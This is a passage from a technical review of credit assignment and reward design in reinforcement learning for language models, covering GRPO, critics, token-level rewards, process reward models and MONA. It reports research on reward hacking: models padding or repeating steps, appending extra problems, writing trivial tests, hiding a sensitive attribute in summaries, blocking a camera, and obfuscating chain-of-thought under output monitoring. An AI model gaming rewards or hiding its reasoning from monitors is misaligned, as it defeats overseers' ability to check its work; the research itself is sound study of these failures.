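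When the penalty for a wrong answer is divided by its length, each token of a 1,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of a 100-token answer does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this partly explains why answers grow longer during training, which others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards. It stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance. They also found the division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, although the published formula doesn't include it.

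Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. For a question with success rate $p$ and right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the success rate on a question, instead of the average success rate. A higher success rate on any single question is still better, but going from 98 to 99 per cent on an easy question counts about four times as much as going from 50 to 51 per cent on a harder one.

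The distortion is worse when the outcome is random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain events, and that removing the division by the standard deviation largely prevents this. If a model predicts an event with probability $q$ and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, raising $q$ slightly gains $1/q$ per unit if the event happens and loses $1/(1-q)$ if it doesn't. On average, these effects balance when $q$ is the true frequency. But all the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome, and when their predictions are close together, dividing by the standard deviation cancels both factors, leaving +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. For an event that happens 70 per cent of the time, the average push is then $0.7-0.3=0.4$ upwards, whatever $q$ is, so the model moves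 towards certainty.

Small groups add further errors. For a single prompt, *SocialRL* (2026) shows that GRPO recovers the direction of the exact gradient as the group size $G$ grows, with an error proportional to $1/G$. If all the answers in a group score the same, the group provides no learning signal. With eight answers and a 99 per cent success rate, this happens about 92 per cent of the time.

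*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) makes a case for the division, interpreting it as an automatic adjustment of the step size, but *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that it amplifies noise on prompts whose rewards vary little. The division may not matter much in short runs. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on school maths problems. It solved 52.9 and 54.4 per cent of them in two runs without either division, compared with 52.6 per cent in a standard run. The two runs differed from each other by about as much as they did from the standard run.

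### Learned values and fresh completions

PPO tries to reduce the noise by training a value network, or critic, to predict the final reward from each prefix. It can use the predictions $\hat V$ in different ways. One extreme takes the final reward minus the current prediction, and the other takes the change in the prediction across one token:

$$\hat A_t=r(c,y)-\hat V(s_{t-1})\qquad\text{or}\qquad\hat A_t=\hat V(s_t)-\hat V(s_{t-1})$$

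In the first formula, $\hat V$ is only a baseline, so even a useless critic causes no bias. The second has much less noise from later steps, but any error in $\hat V(s_t)$ becomes undeserved credit for the token that led to that state. Many implementations mix the two.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared these predictions with estimates of each reasoning step's true value, which they obtained by having the model complete the solution 256 times from that step. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths, the share of the PPO critic's predictions within 0.05 of these estimates rose gradually to 65 per cent. When the critic had to pick the best of five next steps, it did little better than chance for most of the training. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions, where the outcome should be easier to predict.

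The critic had scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns. A critic could probably do that by telling easy problems from hard ones, which helps little in choosing between steps of the same solution.

VinePPO replaces the critic's predictions with the average reward of nine fresh completions sampled from each step by the current model. The resulting advantage estimates are unbiased even with one completion per step. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so comparing them isolates the effect of credit assignment unusually well.

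| Model | Time per iteration, compared with PPO | Updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | Up to 5 times longer | 9 times fewer | 3 times less |
| 7 billion parameters | Up to 2 times longer | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

VinePPO also reached higher final accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both sets of maths problems, with the larger gain on the harder set. Most reasoning steps had an advantage close to zero, as in the four-step example, so giving every step equal credit mostly credits steps that made almost no difference. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cautions that feeding a partial text back into a model may not exactly reproduce the model's original internal state, so the values are unbiased only for that way of restarting.

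Two years later, critics still had the same weakness. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a PPO critic correctly predicted whether the chance of success had risen or fallen between two points in a solution. The critic was right 50.3 per cent of the time at the start of training and 45.9 per cent at the end. In one example, the model went from a correct step to the false claim that $x=0$ was the only solution. The chance of success, estimated from sampled completions, fell by 0.99, but the critic predicted a small rise.

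Their remedy uses Bayes' rule. If the reward is 1 or 0, each token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{P(y_t\mid s_{t-1},\text{success})}{P(y_t\mid s_{t-1},\text{failure})}$$

TPPO's critic outputs one number per token and adds them up to get the log-odds. It learns only from the final outcomes, with no extra completions. On maths problems, two models scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher when trained this way than when trained with PPO.

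Better tracking of individual steps may not be the main reason. With the same policy and loss function, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7 per cent of the time and an ordinary critic 50.7 per cent, both close to chance. TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's during most of training, but this is a weak test because, when rewards are 0 or 1, subtracting any prediction strictly between them from the final reward gives the correct sign. TPPO's predictions always lie in that range, while PPO's can fall outside it.

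Other recent methods keep GRPO's shared advantage but give more weight to tokens that seem important. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) finds these tokens by tracing how information flows through the model's attention. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradients of a reward model instead, and keeps the sign and mean of the shared advantage. Hu, Zhu and colleagues report better results than GRPO in all four settings they tried.

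Unequal weights can introduce bias even when the mean stays the same. Suppose a prefix is already promising, so the final reward exceeds the group's average by 0.4 whichever of two tokens comes next. If one token has a weight of 1.5 and the other 0.5, they receive average credits of 0.6 and 0.2. Training then makes the first token more likely, although choosing it doesn't raise the reward. Weights that depend only on the prefix would avoid this bias, because they would be the same for both tokens.

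### Dividing one reward among the tokens

Another group of methods leaves the reward model unchanged and splits its score for a finished answer, $r(c,y)$, into token rewards. Attention Based Credit (ABC), from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), splits the score in proportion to the reward model's attention. If the last layer gives token $t$ a share $\alpha_t$ of the attention, the token's reward is $\alpha_t\,r(c,y)$.

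*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward among words or phrases using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a jointly earned payoff. A phrase's Shapley value is the average change in the reward model's score when that phrase is added to the incomplete text, taken over every possible order of adding the phrases. Unlike ABC, this method can give some phrases in a good answer negative credit. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added to the text so far.

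All three papers claim that their method preserves the optimal policy, citing the theorem on potential-based rewards. RED's claim is correct. Its potential is the reward model's score for the text so far, and its total differs from the outcome reward only by a constant for the prompt, so it passes the sum test. For ABC, Chan and colleagues propose the potential

$$\Phi(s_t)=r(c,y)\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i$$

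But this "potential" contains the finished answer's reward, and the attention shares also depend on the finished answer, so one prefix can have many different "potentials" depending on what comes later. Cao and colleagues prove a different result for SCAR, that each answer's token rewards add up to its outcome reward. Every policy therefore has the same expected total as before, but this doesn't guarantee that an ordinary training algorithm will find the best policy.

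The difficulty is that most algorithms ignore rewards from before the current token. Normally this is safe, because a token can't affect rewards that the model has already received. If $\rho_k$ is the reward for token $k$, the average update loses the term

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k<t}\rho_k\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_{t-1})\Big]$$

which is zero if each earlier $\rho_k$ depends only on the text up to token $k$. With ABC or SCAR, the choice of $y_t$ can change the shares of earlier tokens, and the term needn't be zero.

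Suppose an answer begins with opening O and ends with either X or Y. The reward model gives the complete answer OX a score of 10 and OY a score of 8. Scored on their own, O gets 4, X gets 2 and Y gets 8. An empty answer gets 0.

| Answer | Outcome reward | RED: opening, ending | SCAR: opening, ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OX | 10 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 |
| OY | 8 | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |

Both methods preserve the totals. But after O, an algorithm that counts only later rewards compares 6 for X with 4 for Y under RED, and correctly ranks X higher. Under SCAR it compares 4 for X with 6 for Y and ranks Y higher, because half the weight in each ending's Shapley value goes to how well the ending scores without the opening, which the model has already written. ABC would lead to the same mistake if 60 per cent of the reward model's attention fell on the opening in OX and 25 per cent in OY.

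Cao and colleagues mix the token rewards with the original final reward in two of their three tasks, with a weight of 0.8 on the token rewards. With that weight, X scores 5.2 and Y scores 6.4, so the ranking is still wrong. Crediting every token with the full total would avoid the bias, but then dividing the reward would have no effect.

RED's safety has a similar limit. The rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to the final score minus the reward model's score for the prefix before $t$. If the algorithm uses that full sum, RED is REINFORCE with the prefix score as a baseline, which can reduce noise but adds no information beyond the final reward about which tokens are good. If the algorithm gives more weight to nearby rewards, errors in the prefix scores matter, and ordinary reward models are trained only on finished answers.

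The bias doesn't necessarily make these methods worse, since a model can learn faster from slightly biased updates if they have much less noise. SCAR raised the average reward on film reviews from 6.86 to 9.27, and on summaries from 1.60 to 4.35. An AI judge preferred its summaries to those from ordinary training 61 per cent of the time. But splitting the reward evenly, without any information about which tokens mattered, also improved both averages, to 7.73 and 1.68.

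The evidence on ABC is mixed. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that ABC beat ordinary training on a dialogue dataset, with an average reward of 6.24 against 5.94. In RED's question-answering experiments, ABC did worse than ordinary PPO.

Credit is easier to assign when a failure is irreversible. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) trains a model on labels that record whether a simulated robot has broken an unknown safety rule. The model gives each step a factor and multiplies the factors together to predict the chance that the robot has not yet broken the rule. If that chance falls from 0.9 to 0.09 in one step, the step has a factor of 0.1 and receives most of the blame. Each factor depends only on what has happened so far, so later events can't change it. Even so, the paper describes the credits only as useful substitutes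 for the true costs of the steps.

### When an output reward changes the reasoning

Correct credit can also reach steps that a developer didn't want to train. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising such signs in the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions. They proposed penalising only the output, using a monitor that can't see the reasoning.

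*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that this can still make the reasoning less informative. The policy gradient explains one of the reasons. If $z$ is the reasoning and $o$ the output, then

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[r(o)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid c)+\nabla\log\pi(o\mid c,z)\big)\big]$$

The reward depends only on the output $o$, but it also multiplies the update for the reasoning $z$. Suppose candid reasoning leads to a penalised output 60 per cent of the time and guarded reasoning 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 1, guarded reasoning has an expected reward 0.5 higher, so training favours it even though nobody has scored the reasoning. The gradient is correct, because the reasoning does affect how likely the penalty is.

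Training a model's outputs can also change its reasoning through generalisation. The same network writes both, so a model that learns to make its outputs look harmless may start to write harmless-looking reasoning as well.

The paper proposes a remedy for each. One applies the output penalty only to the output tokens, while the reward for solving the task still trains the reasoning. In the example, the penalty would then no longer directly favour guarded reasoning. The other uses separate models for the reasoning and the output, so that changes to one don't carry over to the other through shared weights. In the paper's experiments, these remedies gave a better combination of readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training.

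Applying the penalty only to the output tokens is a deliberate departure from the exact gradient of the total reward. If a model could avoid a harmful output only by planning differently, the penalty would no longer train it to do so.

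## Step rewards that models exploit

Even perfect credit assignment can train the wrong behaviour. If a bad answer gets a higher total reward than a good one, more accurate credit assignment only leads the model to the bad answer sooner. Step rewards are prone to this because training usually adds them up, and scores that describe partial generations well can have a misleading sum.

### From sensible scores to a bad total

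Suppose a process reward model scores each step by how promising the solution looks after it. A correct solution has four steps, each scored 0.95. A wrong solution has ten steps and scores 0.8 on the first nine and 0 on the last, where the mistake becomes obvious. These are reasonable scores, but their sums are

$$4\times0.95=3.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 9\times0.8+0=7.2$$

A model that maximises the sum will choose the wrong solution. It would score even higher by delaying the last step, since each extra step that merely looks promising earns another 0.8.

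Rewarding each step only for the change in score removes this incentive, because steps that leave the score unchanged add no reward. If the score is 0.5 before the first step, the correct solution gets 0.45 at the first step and nothing afterwards. The wrong one gets 0.3, then nothing for eight steps, then −0.8, for a total of −0.5.

The classic early case is Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm's 1998 experiment, in which a program learned to ride a bicycle in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They noted that such circles are also physically stable, so the behaviour was both easy and highly rewarded. Language models still make the same mistake when they write rewards. Wang and colleagues, whose grid-world agents had to find keys and open doors, list "reward flooding" among the common failures and warn that a bonus given at every step can favour longer attempts or delay the end of the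 task. Their automatic check flags any run in which the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 while the success rate is below 0.2. High reward with little success is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### A bad rule or a bad scorer

There are two possible causes. The rule that combines the scores may change the ranking of outputs even if every score is right, as the sum does above. Or the scorer may be wrong, so an output gets a high score it doesn't deserve. The table below applies five rules to the two solutions and to a version of the wrong one with 20 trivial but correct steps, each scored 1, inserted before the final error.

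| Rule | Correct, 4 steps | Wrong, 10 steps | Wrong, padded to 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.8 | 7.2 | 27.2 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Worst step | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of changes, starting from 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum after subtracting 0.9 and capping each step at 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

Averaging ranks the correct solution first, but padding still raises the wrong solution's average. The last three rules also rank the correct solution first, and they don't reward padding.

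Now suppose the scorer misses the final error and gives that step 0.97. The changes for the ten-step solution then add up to 0.47, slightly more than the 0.45 of the correct one. The rule is still sound, but it relies on the last score, which is wrong. Fixing this requires a better scorer or a reliable check of the outcome. The plain sum, by contrast, would fail even with a perfect scorer.

### Appending, splitting and merging

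Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) observed both causes in *ScalePRM*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO, sampling 16 solutions to each problem. A 14-billion-parameter model scored each solution by writing a short justification for each step, marking the step correct or incorrect, and then judging the whole solution. They tried several ways of turning these judgements into a reward, and the models learned a different exploit for each.

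When the reward was only the scorer's final verdict, models learned to append a second problem to their answers. In one example, a model answered a question about a woman's morning walk incorrectly, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, which the question hadn't asked for, and received the full reward of 1. Training rewards reached 1 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. This reward doesn't add up step scores, so the failure came from the scorer, which judged the wrong problem. A scorer trained only to give verdicts on final answers also failed, but only after about 400 steps. The remedy was a format check that allows one answer and nothing after it.

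Models split their steps when the reward gave some weight to the share of steps marked correct:

$$0.4\times\frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}}+0.6\times\text{verdict}$$

The model solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later. Both solutions reached the same correct answer, and the extra steps spelled out trivial operations. If one step is marked wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by only about 0.01. But if all 16 solutions get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns these small differences into full-sized advantages.

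Models merged steps under a rule that gave each correct step a reward of one divided by the number of steps. The rewards for a fully correct solution add up to 1 regardless of the number of steps, but the rule also subtracts the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.1, each step of a perfect ten-step solution has an advantage of zero, while a perfect one-step solution has an advantage of 0.9 (before dividing by the standard deviation). The models therefore packed entire solutions into one step. The scorer added to the problem because it usually marked the opening part of the merged step as correct.

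Another rule applied a solution's advantage only to steps whose marks agreed with it, so that correct steps in a failed solution were not penalised. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew longer under this rule too. The scorer handled long solutions badly and marked few of their steps as wrong. Rahman and colleagues still got their best accuracy with this rule, an average of 44.0 per cent over three sets of competition problems, apparently with the penalty in place. The verdict with the format check reached 41.1 per cent, and a reward for matching the known answer reached 38. Two of the three sets have only 30 problems each, so the differences are uncertain. The step marks seem to have added about three points at most, and they introduced several new ways for the model to exploit the reward.

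### Repetition

A simpler exploit is repetition. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Jiaxuan Gao et al., 2024) tested learned rewards on top of a reward for correct answers. Some of the reward models were good at choosing among finished solutions, yet training with them could give worse results than training on correctness alone. Models learned to collect reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes the same contrast more generally. Process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selection and search, but the advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning.

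In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) measured the repetition. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two existing kinds of process reward and no check of the final answer, and tracked what share of the two- and three-word sequences in each response repeated earlier ones. Under both rewards, this share rose almost to its maximum and responses became very long. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In one response, the model began a problem about an arithmetic sequence sensibly, made an error, and then wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over.

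Models also exploit step rewards outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judge models, which criticise two answers and then choose the better one. A judge can choose correctly half the time by guessing, so the training added a process reward for criticisms that resembled those people had written. When this reward measured recall, the share of the human points that the judge covered, judges produced long lists of criticisms to match more of those points. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but late in training the judges began to repeat identical criticisms, and the process reward rose while the reward for correct choices fell. The paper gives no figures for this. Its remedy was to tell the model that compared the criticisms to look for repetition first, which repairs the scorer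 but leaves the combining rule unchanged.

### Differences and clipping

Jiaxuan Gao and co-authors proposed two changes to the combining rule. One uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward. The other subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, as in the last row of the table above. Both limit a solution's total reward, however long the solution is. With these changes, the learned rewards improved all the models they tested.

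Differences are safer in theory because they pass the sum test if the last step uses the true outcome reward. But they don't help a developer favour sound reasoning over a lucky guess, because two solutions with the same outcome receive the same total reward.

Clipping lets the steps influence the ranking, but it favors short solutions. With a threshold of 0.9, a careful solution of 20 steps, each scored 0.85, totals −1. A one-line guess scored 0.3 totals −0.6, so it ranks higher. A large enough separate reward for correct answers can outweigh this effect.

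### Scoring by the worst step

Jie Cheng and co-authors argued in 2025 that most reward exploitation comes from summing step rewards. Their method, PURE, sets the value of a partial generation to the lowest step reward still to come instead of the total, so extra steps can't raise its value. They report that training with the ordinary sum collapsed almost immediately, while models trained with PURE matched the results of training on verified answers in about 30 per cent of the training steps.

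The worst-step rule depends heavily on the scorer's least reliable judgement. If the scorer wrongly gives low scores to 5 per cent of good steps, independently of each other, 40 per cent of perfect ten-step solutions will receive a low score. Longer solutions suffer more, so a model could score higher by merging steps. The rule also rewards improvement only in the worst step. As Zhang and colleagues note, the PURE paper acknowledges that the method remains prone to exploitation when no verified answers are available. PURE's best model combined the step scores with verified answers for a tenth of the problems.

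### Tying the steps to the outcome

Zhang and colleagues' own method, conditional reward modelling (CRM), changes both the scorer and the rule. The scorer estimates $h_t$, the probability that the solution goes wrong at step $t$ if it has been right so far. The predicted chance that the whole solution is right is the product of the factors $1-h_t$, and the step rewards are their logarithms:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log(1-h_t)=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)=\log P(\text{correct})$$

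No step can earn more than zero, so padding doesn't pay, and the total always refers to the finished solution.

The paper justifies these rewards with the theorem on potential-based rewards, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The derivation starts from an original reward of zero, under which every policy is optimal, and uses a potential that differs between endings, so all of the preference for correct solutions comes from the potential. The method maximises the average logarithm of predicted success, so a model that is right less often can score higher. A model whose solutions all have a predicted chance of success of 0.6 scores −0.51. A model whose solutions are evenly split between 0.99 and 0.3 is right more often, at 64.5 per cent, but scores −0.61.

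In practice the method did well. All the rows below start from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| CRM with $1-h_t$ as the step reward | 71.4 | 13.3 | 36.8 |
| CRM with $\log(1-h_t)$ | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Verified answers only | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
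| PURE and verified answers | 82.4 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| CRM and verified answers | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

(The figures are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt.)

The two CRM rows without verified answers are the most informative because they use the same scorer. Dropping the logarithm lowered the average by almost 12 points, so the combining rule evidently matters a good deal. But taking logarithms of an ordinary process reward model's scores didn't help (35.3), so a good rule isn't enough with every scorer.

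Without the logarithm, each step has a positive reward, which should lengthen responses, but they became shorter. This may be because the method's advantage calculation can penalise tokens near the end of a response for having little reward still to come. Unexpectedly, adding verified answers to CRM lowered the AIME score from 13 problems out of 30 to 10, which suggests that much of the variation on that test is chance.

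Another way to tie steps to the outcome is to reward good steps only if the final answer is right. The judge models of Wang and colleagues received a reward of 1 for a correct choice, a bonus if their criticism also matched the human criticism, and nothing for a wrong choice. Over seven tests, accuracy averaged 63.4 per cent with this condition, 62.8 when the bonus was unconditional, and 61.6 with no bonus. (The paper reports 64.8 for the full method, but that isn't the average of its seven scores.) The condition appears to help a little, but a judge that has chosen correctly can still repeat itself to get the bonus.

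### Using step scores only when everything fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, May 2026) uses a process reward model's step scores only when every solution in a group is wrong and GRPO has no signal. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO. To calculate a step's credit from the scores, it adds the step's own score to all later ones, subtracts the group's average of these sums, and divides the result by their standard deviation.

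The gate matters more than the rule for combining scores, as shown by a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths tests.

| Rule for combining step scores | Step scores always used | Only when every solution fails |
|---|---|---|
| Product over the whole solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of this step's score and later ones | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Ordinary GRPO scored 24.8 per cent and Dr. GRPO, the variant without the two divisions, scored 26.6. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20 per cent over GRPO, which is an average of relative changes. Average accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and about 70 per cent of that gain comes from a single test. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain is 1.6 points.

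They also used a second process reward model to detect exploitation. On hard problems, a model trained on the product rule scored 0.51 on average with the reward model used in training and 0.03 with the second. The VeriGate model scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both models answered less than 2 per cent of the problems correctly, so the comparison shows that the VeriGate model overfitted less to one scorer, but not that it was better at mathematics.

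VeriGate still adds up step scores. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all the sums in a group changes nothing, which rules out one kind of exploitation. But if a stylistic trick adds 0.1 to the score of every step, the sum at the first step rises by 1.0 in a ten-step solution and by 0.4 in a four-step one. Long wrong solutions can therefore still gain from the trick in groups where every solution is wrong. Before training, 46 per cent of the problems in the MATH dataset and 83 per cent in a harder one produced such groups. The gate limits the damage mainly because training goes back to rewarding correctness once any solution in a group is right.

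### Withholding the outcome

CRM, PURE with verified answers and VeriGate all treat the outcome as more trustworthy than the step scores. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors at Google DeepMind proposed a nearly opposite method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), for cases where a model can exploit the outcome reward itself through a multi-step plan.

Let $\rho_t$ be the reward that arrives at step $t$, and let $F(s_{t-1},y_t)$ be an overseer's approval of that step, based on what the overseer expects it to lead to. The credit for the step is

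$$\text{ordinary training: }\sum_{k\ge t}\rho_k\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: }\rho_t+F(s_{t-1},y_t)$$

Under MONA, nothing that happens later can reinforce an earlier step. The model still takes steps that prepare for the future, but only those whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

In one of the experiments, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the program passes thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and trivial ones every time. Ordinary training then gives trivial tests an average reward of 1 and thorough ones 0.6, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer who reads the tests before any program exists might give the thorough ones 0.9 and the trivial ones 0.2, and the program's later success doesn't affect that reward. In the actual experiment, ordinary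 training led to undemanding tests and worse programs, and MONA avoided this.

In a second experiment, the model summarises a loan application and then uses the summary to make a decision. The reward favours decisions biased by a sensitive attribute of the applicant. Ordinary training can teach the model to hide the attribute in the wording of the summary, where an overseer won't notice it. MONA removes this incentive because the summary gets no credit for the decision that follows. In the third experiment, set in a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in, and the ordinary agent learns to block the camera and push in more boxes. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so the MONA agent has no reason to learn it and pushes in one box.

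In all three settings, the overseer can prevent the exploit without detecting it, by withholding approval from steps that have no visible purpose. This is a considerable advantage over methods that depend on catching bad behaviour, though the experiments are small. The language model tasks have two steps, and the longer task uses a simple grid.

By design, MONA obtains less of the measured reward than ordinary training does. This is harmless when the difference comes from cheating, but MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The clever substitution in the earlier maths example would look reckless to many overseers, and under MONA its eventual success could never change their rating. When a problem has a known answer, the outcome is hard to fake, so MONA gives up a lot for little protection.

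The overseer's approval is also a step score, and it can be wrong. MONA prevents exploits that spread over several steps but not those that fit into one. If a complete solution counts as a single step, a model could still append a solved problem to it and fool the overseer. Shorter steps make this harder but require more judgements, each based on less information.

MONA doesn't add later approvals to a step's reward, so an early step gains nothing from padding that follows it. But if the overseer approves of steps merely because they are correct, restating the problem may score 0.99 and a real attempt at the next step 0.8. A model that maximizes only the current approval will then restate the problem indefinitely. To prevent this, the overseer has to score steps by expected progress, which is harder to judge than correctness.

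Overseers may also be tempted to improve their forecasts by studying which steps preceded high rewards. If those rewards came from exploits, the overseers would learn to approve of the steps that set up the exploits. Their approvals would then indirectly expose the model to the outcomes that MONA withholds from it.
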